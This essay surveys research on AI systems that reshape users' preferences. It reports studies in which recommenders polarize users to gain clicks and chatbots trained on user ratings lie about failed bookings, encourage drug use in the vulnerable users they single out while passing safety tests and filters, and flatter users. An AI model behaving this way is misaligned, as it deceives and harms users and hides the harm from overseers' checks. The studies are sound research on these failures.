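People often judge better in hindsight than in advance. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which moral preferences an AI system should follow when they change over time. It suggests giving more weight to people's later decisions if they made them after thinking through all the information in front of them. Without a condition like this, though, the later self is the easiest judge to corrupt. Under final reward, even a system that looks only one step ahead does better by pushing Bob, because Bob would rate the push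 at 100 after being pushed, but would rate inaction at 10 if left alone.

Under this objective, the assistant makes Derek write at every step but the last. It then stops, so that the ambitious Derek returns in time to look back with pleasure on years he hated while living them. If the assistant makes a new plan at every step and looks at least two steps ahead, it never stops making him write, because each new plan puts off stopping until its last step.

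The same problem arises for *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that she is better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that judgment, and said it should require her approval both before and after.

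A later self's satisfaction can also be a sign of loss. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) begins with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He stops wanting them only because he can't have them, yet if only satisfied wants matter, keeping them from him does no harm. Elster calls such a preference an *adaptive preference* and asks why satisfying wants should be the test of justice if the available options shape those wants. Similarly, if a feed stops showing long investigations, a reader may decide that she never cared for them, and her contentment is then poor evidence that nothing was lost.

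The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about adaptation on a larger scale, among people who expect little because they have long lived with poverty or discrimination. Their *capability approach* looks at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well or get an education, without relying on how satisfied they feel. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes such adaptation as subjective well-being that is higher than a person's circumstances warrant. Elster's narrower idea is that people unconsciously reject what they can't have, to escape the pain of wanting it.

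Many adaptive preferences are sensible. A man who will never play professional football does well to care about something else. The fox is also a misleading example, because in the usual telling he is wrong that the grapes are sour. If he had lost his taste for grapes, he would have made no mistake. One test for the good cases is whether the person approves of the preference on reflection. This test accepts many ordinary tastes, but it gives the decision back to the person who has changed. It is also hard to say how much reflection is enough. People can endorse a muddled preference after a little thought, and nobody can know all the lives they might have led.

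*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) criticizes philosophers for focusing so relentlessly on adaptation. That criticism has some force for recommender systems. Bob's new taste isn't a case of sour grapes, because nobody took ordinary videos away from him, so a test for adaptation alone would miss what happened to him.

Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in her life and bad for her from another. After a life-changing experience, what she now wants may be better for her than what she would otherwise have wanted, but her earlier self might still have been better off changing in some other way. If this is right, it could be bad for Bob that a website converted him but good for him now to get the videos he likes. A developer who looked only at the benefit of today's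 videos would miss the earlier loss.

### Judging a life one has not lived

The earlier self may also not understand what she is judging. The main example in L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is having a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* explains that nobody can know in advance what being a parent will be like, and that becoming one often rearranges a person's core preferences and goals around the child. A woman who dreads parenthood may therefore be wrong about how it would feel. If she becomes a parent and loves being one, she is judging by preferences that parenthood gave her. Carroll and colleagues read Paul as arguing that people have no rational basis for choosing to change themselves in this way.

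One reply is that people don't have to predict their later preferences. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) says some philosophers think that parts of being a parent are objectively meaningful, and that a person can understand these parts beforehand even if she can't imagine the experience. That understanding might be enough for a rational choice. But Paul's problem concerns choices that people make for themselves, and a recommender can change someone who never chose to change. *Transformative Experiences* lists whether it is wrong to cause such an experience in someone else as a question that remains difficult.

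Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a way to decide without making one self the only judge. A person scores each option by taking a weighted average of the values her past, present and future selves assign to it, then picks the option with the highest score. If influenced Bob has weight w and natural Bob has the rest, a push is worth 200w − 100 per step and inaction is worth 10 − 110w. Pushing scores higher when w is above 11/31, or about 35%, so giving the two Bobs equal weight would be enough to justify converting him.

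Carroll and colleagues call this theory a significant step forward but see two difficulties. If a person sets new weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead to plans that she later abandons. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the values. When natural Bob rates a push at −100, he may already have considered how much he cares about one day being a happy conspiracy theorist, and applying the weights would then count that concern twice.

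### The self without the system and the ideal self

Natural shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. This baseline seems to provide a standard that the system can't corrupt but that can still develop over time. It protects Bob but not Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the assistant and so is still judged by a preference for writing. The baseline also includes harmful changes that would have happened without the system. If a lonely teenager would have drifted into gambling with no AI involved, this objective would have a system serve the gambler's wishes.

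Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids any policy that changes how the person's state of mind develops. A math tutor would break this rule by getting a pupil to enjoy algebra. Neither objective lets a system help people become better than they would have been without it. A widely used system could also shift the baseline, because even a person who never opens a feed lives among people whose tastes have been shaped by feeds.

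Under privileged reward, the judge can be an ideal version of the person. One example is *coherent extrapolated volition*, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to go by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. No one can ask this ideal self what it wants. A developer could try to infer its wishes from what real people do, but this requires separating their wants from their mistakes. When a weak chess player loses, his moves alone don't show whether he played badly or wanted to lose. Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that this separation is impossible in general without further assumptions, so in practice whoever describes the ideal self decides what it wants.

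### When every self must agree

ParetoUD avoids choosing among selves by giving each of them a veto. Its first requirement, *unambiguous desirability*, is that every state of mind the person could reach must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing:

total R(θ) under the policy ≥ total R(θ) under doing nothing, for every θ

The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is acceptable only if no participant would rather walk away. It doesn't require a person's different selves to rate things on the same scale, so a system gains nothing by making someone rate more generously.

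The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career. It doesn't rank them, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide whether Taylor becomes a cook or a teacher.

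Such agreement is rare when a change affects what a person cares about. Natural Bob vetoes every push, even if influenced Bob is enthusiastic about it. A veto can block good changes just as easily, and even versions of Bob who may never exist have one. Suppose Bob would welcome a short course on how to check sources, but would hate it if conspiracy videos had converted him. If the system could convert him, the course fails the test, even though he has never seen such a video. The more ways a system can change people, the more vetoes there are. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when the rule only allows the system to do nothing, developers should ask whether to build it at all.

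That would rule out some useful products, since tutors and therapy chatbots are often meant to change people. It would also rule out the personal trainer, because the tired Diana vetoes the nudge. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, and they would also fit a pupil who resents algebra until a tutor gets her to love it.

If a system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no objective based only on those numbers can be right for both. One objection is that the model must have left out whatever makes the cases different, and that better measurement would supply it. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but doubt that developers could learn everything relevant from people and include it in the rewards. They are also unsure that the system should nudge Diana, since she may have every right to be left on her couch.

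The missing information may lie in how the change came about. Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole path of a person's preferences by whether it is coherent, reflectively endorsed, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and empowering. These criteria could distinguish a trainer who gives Diana honest encouragement from a site that misleads Bob. They still rely partly on the judgment of the person who was changed, because one of them is that person's approval.

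### Harms that need no judge

Some harms can be detected without asking anyone what they want. If Alice's assistant soothes her worries about unhealthy food, a blood test can still show the harm to her health. A bank statement shows a debt whether or not the borrower minds it, and a false belief about a vaccine stays false however much its holder likes the videos it came from. These standards are independent of the system's influence, at least when the system changes only what people want.

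*Objective list theory* holds that certain things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Sen and Nussbaum's concern with what people can do is close to this view, as is the claim that parenthood has a meaning people can grasp in advance. Under objective list theory, we can say that illness has harmed Alice without first deciding between the two versions of her.

Measurements still need interpretation. A mortgage and a gambling debt can be the same size, and a nurse who gave up a banking career may be poorer and more tired without having been harmed, because she thinks the work is worth it. Weighing a harm against something the person values again depends on her preferences, which a system may have changed. Someone also has to write the list of harms. If an official overrules a contented user, the user can fairly ask whose values the list reflects. The people who write it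 also use feeds and chatbots, which may have changed their preferences too.

Happiness is a weaker standard than health. If we judged by happiness, we would see the harm in Derek's misery as a poet but overlook the harm to Alice, whose assistant makes her happier as her health gets worse.

The list also leaves out changes in taste, politics, faith, ambition and affection that don't damage a person's health, finances or grasp of the facts. If Bob's videos gave him a lasting contempt for his neighbors without making any false claims, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. A man might lose interest in his oldest friends and prefer a chatbot while staying healthy, solvent and well informed.

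*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would replace a man's desires with new ones. He would be better off on every general measure of subjective well-being, including how fully his desires were satisfied, and his beliefs about the world would be accurate. If subjective well-being is all that matters, he should take the pill. To object, he has to appeal to the things he cares about now, which he wouldn't miss after taking it.

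## Simulations of recommenders and chatbots that learn from users

In a simulation, researchers write the users' initial preferences themselves, so they keep an independent standard however much the system changes its users afterward. On a real platform, nobody has a full record of what users wanted before the system reached them. Simulations can also test whether training finds the policies that gain by changing people, which Theorem 1 leaves open. Since 2020, several groups have trained recommenders and chatbots on simulated users to find out.

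### Systems that change their own inputs

Most machine learning assumes that a system's predictions don't affect the data it later receives. When they do, Krueger and colleagues call the resulting change in the data auto-induced distributional shift. Suppose a program trained on summer data predicts car crashes and warns drivers. If the drivers brake in time, the drop in crashes is auto-induced, and it is what the designers wanted. Winter snow would also change the program's inputs, but that shift isn't auto-induced, because the snow would have come without the program.

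A recommender can change its inputs by changing who uses the site, for example by showing inflammatory posts that drive moderates away, or by changing what the same users click on. Only the second can be an induced preference shift, but a developer who tracks a single accuracy figure could mistake either one for an improvement in the recommender's predictions.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the training method would not lead a system to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and practice. A different training method may *reveal* the incentive, so that the system acts on it. A developer could therefore keep the same measure of success, adopt a stronger training method, and find that the system starts changing its users.

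To find out which methods do this, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests," tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly exploit any incentive its training revealed. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. It is scored on squared error, so if its predictions didn't affect the numbers, it would do best to predict zero for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other number loses all its variance at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Moving a prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance, σ², from the next error. This lowers the total error whenever σ² is above 0.25. A learner passes the test if it keeps predicting values near zero anyway.

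With ordinary training, the learners passed the test. Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, so a prediction gets no credit for making the next step easier. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. A learner that has drifted above 0.5 faces an easier task by the time of the comparison, so it scores well and is copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the scoring had not changed.

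The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately than cooperating, but it lowers the next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the immediate reward, so a learner passes by defecting. Cooperation counts as failure because it means giving up immediate reward to improve later inputs, as a recommender does when it sacrifices clicks to change a user.

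Learners with ordinary training almost always defected, while population-based training often produced cooperators. Larger populations made cooperation more likely because they more often included a few cooperators by chance, and shorter intervals did so by giving those cooperators more opportunities to spread.

Population-based training produced some cooperators even when it compared learners after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also picks up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous step, so it tends to collect the better rewards in the bottom row of the table. A lone defector among cooperators earns 0.5 once, then drops to −0.5, the lowest score in the group, because of its earlier defection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience,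 was misled by the same correlation in 10 of 30 runs without population-based training, though only when given a favorable starting point. Even so, this shows that a learner set up to ignore future rewards may not behave that way.

Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners among copies of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner to arrive, which becomes more likely to be copied instead. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners compared at every step, where cooperation still reached about 20%.

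### A news site that reshapes its readers

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The more users of that type like the top article, the more often they visit afterwards, and their interest in that type of article always rises. This rise in interest represents how exposure makes a fake story seem more accurate.

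Krueger and colleagues trained a recommender to predict clicks, running 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests moved faster and further from where they began. The site's audience typically came to consist of a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The researchers measured these changes against the users' initial interests and the initial mix of users, which the recommender could not alter.

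Both training methods changed the users, because the rules of the simulation guarantee some change. Users changed more under population-based training than under ordinary training when the recommender's accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. A recommender apparently has to predict users fairly well before it can benefit from changing them. If the same holds outside the simulation, a test on an early, weak version of a product would miss the problem.

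Context swapping did not work on the news site. It made no noticeable difference to the shift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when that training was not used. The readers of each copy of the site develop differently, so a recommender moved to another copy gets readers shaped by a different recommender, and the best behavior differs between copies. Real groups of users would presumably diverge too, which makes this failure more relevant to a platform than the success in the simpler tests.

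### Polarizing users first and pleasing them later

The news recommender learned to predict clicks without planning a sequence of posts, but Russell's warning was mainly about reinforcement learning, which does plan. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested that warning directly. The paper defines *user tampering* as a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions as part of a policy for increasing long-term engagement. Formally, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. This separates tampering from side effects, because a recommender that changes users by accident would make the same recommendations even if they had no effect on preferences.

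In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Hidden probabilities determine whether the user clicks. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans added one rule, based on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. Under this rule, a post from the other side makes a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

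The recommender, trained by Q-learning on five kinds of user, learned a policy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. By then the user had become more partisan, and it showed them left-wing posts for the rest of the session. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. It mostly gave centrists what they already liked, because it could not polarize them under the simulation's rules. The same phases appeared with types of user not seen in training.

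A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. Showing a strong left user eight right-wing posts instead of eight left-wing ones loses about 2.4 expected clicks. If that raised the user's click rate on left-wing posts all the way from 40% to 75%, the next 15 left-wing posts would get about 5.25 extra clicks.

The advantage seems to have been small. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. They find this more worrying, because training kept settling on the manipulative policy when others were about as good. But it also suggests that the incentive to manipulate was fragile. These simulated users never leave, however many posts they dislike, and even a modest risk of losing them might have made the second phase not worth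 pursuing. The comparison is also imperfect, because random recommendations include some from the opposing side and so polarize users a little by chance.

### Estimating a shift before deployment

A developer would like to detect such a policy before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do this for recommenders in 2022, before the Dynamic Reward model. Their method uses records that platforms already keep of which items each user saw and which they chose.

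The method trains a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from their history. Nobody can check that estimate directly, so the developer has to assume a rule that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of a user choosing an item grows exponentially with how well it matches their preferences. Training adjusts the network until the preferences it infers, combined with this rule, predict the choices in the records. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the developer has it produce a list, uses the trained model to predict the user's choice, adds that choice to the user's history, and has the model update its estimate of the user's preferences. Repeating this for many simulated users shows how the new recommender would change their preferences.

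The forecast doesn't say whether a change is bad. Rather than define harmful changes, Carroll and colleagues name a few *safe shifts* that they somewhat trust, and flag recommenders that take users far from them. The simplest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the way preferences would develop if the user saw random lists, which approximates the no-system baseline. They measure the distance from a safe shift as

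D = Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ), averaged over possible outcomes,

where xₜ is the item the user chose at step t, uₜ is what the user preferred by then, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what they would have preferred under the safe shift. Each product measures how well the item fits those preferences. D is therefore the part of the user's satisfaction that depends on the recommender having changed them. For the woman with the news app, it would correspond to the gap between her rating of 4.5 and the 2.5 she would have given without the app.

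The same idea can guide training. A *penalized* recommender is trained to maximize the sum of three scores, which rate the user's choices by their current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if shown random lists.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences are represented as directions on a circle. Users drift toward preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. They all start near the same point, and those who reach certain other parts of the circle choose more predictably, which makes higher engagement possible. The recommenders in the following table trained directly on these users, and their scores are calculated from the users' true preferences. The sums differ slightly from the totals of the other columns because of rounding.

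| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random lists | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

A company that measures engagement sees only the first column of scores, where the unpenalized long-horizon recommender scores best. It achieved this by driving users into one narrow region of the circle, where the things they chose had no value under their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

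The penalty worked well by the standards used to build it, but it also lowered the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on engagement may disagree.

A real developer would have to use the learned model of users in place of the users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders this way, the penalized recommender still ranked higher. But the model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's total as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, and this obscured much of the damage. Its estimate for the penalized recommender was 15.15, close to the true 15.52.

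In the simulation, no recommender can affect the initial preferences or the random-list baseline. On a working platform, both would be less independent of recommenders. A user's "initial" preferences would be those recorded when measurement began, perhaps after years with an earlier feed, and the model would learn how preferences change by observing users whom earlier recommenders had influenced. A random feed also influences people. The method can also flag changes that users would welcome, such as a new interest in astronomy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may lack that incentive.

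### Chatbots that learn whom to please

Chatbots can collect approval more directly, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer trains on those ratings. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot toward highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated this with the updated chatbot.

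They built four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Why the simulated users approved |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage drug abuse, theft or violence | They already wanted to do these things |
| Travel and other bookings | Claim that failed bookings had succeeded | They couldn't see the error |
| Advice on a risky choice | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead | Going ahead gave them a good experience in the short term |
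| Political questions | Agree with any view, however extreme | They already held the view |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some in the advice setting and a fair amount of agreement with users on politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. It also developed in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make the harm significantly worse. The chatbot could therefore learn the harmful behavior without long-term planning.

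These results are about user approval more than changed preferences. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot identified users who already wanted a harmful answer and gave it to them. In the booking setting, it gave users a false belief, which they would discover was false at the airport. Only the advice setting resembles the case of Bob, since the chatbot steers users into an experience that then improves their ratings. Williams and colleagues call their first version of that setting unrealistic because every user who took the harmful step enjoyed it.

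Because most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background details about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on describing the vulnerable users as gullible. Targeting would earn higher ratings than treating everyone the same way because it would satisfy both groups. The developer would therefore see no sign of the harm in user feedback.

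### Tests and filters that missed the harm

Standard safety tests can miss such a chatbot. Williams and colleagues tried published tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts or fair judgment support. Even chatbots trained entirely on users who rewarded harmful answers often scored about the same as the original model. The scores of the chatbot that targeted 2% of users were indistinguishable from the original's. The tests consist of general questions, and this chatbot misbehaved only when it recognized a particular kind of person.

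The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though they improved the test scores. A developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the remedy was working.

Filters did somewhat better. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of the trip, for example by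 raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder to detect than a lie because a considerate travel agent might say the same thing.

The trained chatbots' written reasoning was not much help either. When Williams and colleagues had one of them reason before answering, its reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers had not trained the model on such reasoning, and they caution that it may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

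GPT-4o-mini also provided most of the harm scores in these experiments. These scores are a reasonably independent standard when the chatbot trains only on user ratings, because pleasing users does not change the judge. They are a weaker standard where GPT-4o-mini also did the filtering, because training could then favor the kinds of harm it tends to miss.

### Training on audiences and on real reactions

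Approval can also rise while quality falls even when the audience never changes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training favored the winner. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as claims that went beyond the original product description or article. These source texts were an independent standard because persuasion could not alter them.

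The trained models beat their untrained versions in every setting, though in one case by a negligible margin. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the worst case, one model won 57.5% of its contests on social media while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model also gained on social media, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so winning an audience does not always require more disinformation. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 choices, which suggests that at least some of its appeal to simulated customers carries over to real ones.

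Meta has trained chatbots partly to attract heart emojis, which real users of its Meta AI chatbot left on about one message in a thousand (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained with the most emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary one. The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

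That chatbot was more cheerful, but it also said goodbye for no reason. Users had often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so farewells predicted hearts, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its average helpfulness score, given by a separate model trained on expert ratings, dropped by 16%. Users' hearts did not affect that model, but the chatbot was also trained to score well on it, so the drop may understate the loss in helpfulness. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness.

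This confirms, outside a simulation, that training on users' approval can reward something other than a better answer. Han and colleagues did not measure whether users' preferences changed, and a user who leaves a heart on a cheerful farewell may already have liked cheerful farewells.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

When a simulated recommender changes its users, it uses a weakness that the researchers built into them. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, each top article added 0.003 to a user's interest in its subject before rescaling. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose how strongly an opposing post would polarize a partisan. If either number had been zero, the recommender in that simulation could not have changed what users wanted. The 2% share of vulnerable users in the therapy experiment is also an assumption, not an estimate of how many such people exist. The experiments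 show that if people do respond in these ways, common training methods can learn to use those responses from ratings or clicks alone, without any instruction to manipulate.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting, whereas earlier models mostly assumed that users take in whatever a recommender shows them. It cites surveys in which people make such choices, and psychological research suggesting that opinions can return to a baseline after a temporary change. If a recommender gives up clicks to change these users' preferences, it might never recover the lost clicks.

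Language models that play users can talk and complain, unlike a table of click probabilities, but they still behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the users' ratings in the advice experiment of Williams and colleagues and played the audiences in El and Zou's study, scored 72.1. The simulated users were more cooperative than people, showed less real frustration and gave more positive ratings. A chatbot trained on them could therefore learn to give false reassurance that would work less well on actual customers. The comparison is weaker evidence about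 therapy conversations, where a lonely person might be easier to influence than any simulated one.

Language models can predict only modestly well how far a conversation will move someone, which is the ability that matters most here. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people on a 100-point scale before and after they talked with a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. Four language models then read the conversations and predicted each person's final rating. The correlations between predicted and real shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Two of the models overestimated how far people would move, while GPT-4o underestimated it. GPT-4o was the most accurate, with a typical error of 20 points, but the real shifts had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average shift for everyone would have been almost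 as accurate.

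## Controlled experiments on whether people notice their judgment moving

Randomized experiments test real people instead of simulated ones. Researchers randomly assign some participants to talk to a persuasive chatbot and use the rest to estimate what people's judgments would have been without it.

Whether people notice their judgment changing is harder to establish. Someone may see that a chatbot keeps taking their side without realizing that they have become surer of themselves. Or they may know that they have changed their mind but attribute the change to the chatbot's good arguments. Most experimenters have asked people only for their opinion of the system, such as whether it seemed fair or convincing, and have inferred from the answers whether people noticed its influence.

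### Chatbots that take the user's side

A sycophantic chatbot could please people while worsening their judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was wrong, and readers had blamed the writer of every post used. Another language model then judged whether each response endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

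The models endorsed 51% of the actions that Reddit readers had condemned and 47% of the harmful ones. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. Cheng and colleagues summarize this as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Since 48, 51 and 47 average about 49, the 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed the user's action in 87% of the requests for advice. A relative increase of 48% would put that rate at only 58%.

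These rates exclude responses that took no clear side. For the harmful acts, the typical model took a side on only about 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so its 47% is roughly one in ten of all the statements. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They preregistered all three, filing their plans before collecting data. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed, and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or criticized it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Afterward, everyone rated on a 7-point scale how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise make amends. The table shows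 how the flattered and criticized groups differed.

| What participants did | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Read a reply labeled as coming from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Discussed their own conflict over eight turns | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

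When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

Flattered participants rated the responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often called it "objective," "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their own view, which suggests that many of them did not recognize the flattery. Participants who saw their adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

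Training on such ratings would make the chatbot more sycophantic, even without an influence incentive. People enjoy hearing that they are right, so they could rate flattery more highly without their judgment changing.

In the imagined conflicts, Reddit readers' verdicts are an independent standard, because the chatbot could not affect votes already cast. The real conflicts have no outside verdict, and some of those participants may have been right. Someone with a bullying relative, for example, may do well to stop apologizing. Calling the change harmful in these cases assumes that people are usually too slow to make amends.

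None of the experiments had a neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap between the flattered and criticized groups may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, and the figures don't measure how far flattery moved people from the judgments they would have made without the system.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat one another in ordinary life, where they flatter too, and that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less usable (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026).

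In a response also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers agree that no single human comparison is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as neutral, and they found the same pattern when they used online crowdworkers' judgments instead. They leave open whether close friends would differ more or less from chatbots.

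Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure, since a loyal friend might side with the user as often as a chatbot does. But it hardly affects the experiments, which compare one AI reply with another. Flattery had the same effect when participants thought it came from a person, so if friends flatter as much as chatbots, they distort judgment too. The worry about empathy may also be overstated, because a warm tone made no difference to participants' judgments of the conflict. A developer could therefore keep the warmth and reduce the agreement, though users might still rate the result lower.

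### People who trusted the model that misled them

Errors of judgment are easier to identify on factual questions than in quarrels. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective than arguing against it.

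Participants whom the model had argued toward the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those it had argued away from the theory. The information is judged here by whether the theory is true, which no conversation can change. These ratings should worry developers who rely on user feedback, because the participants who got worse information gave better ratings.

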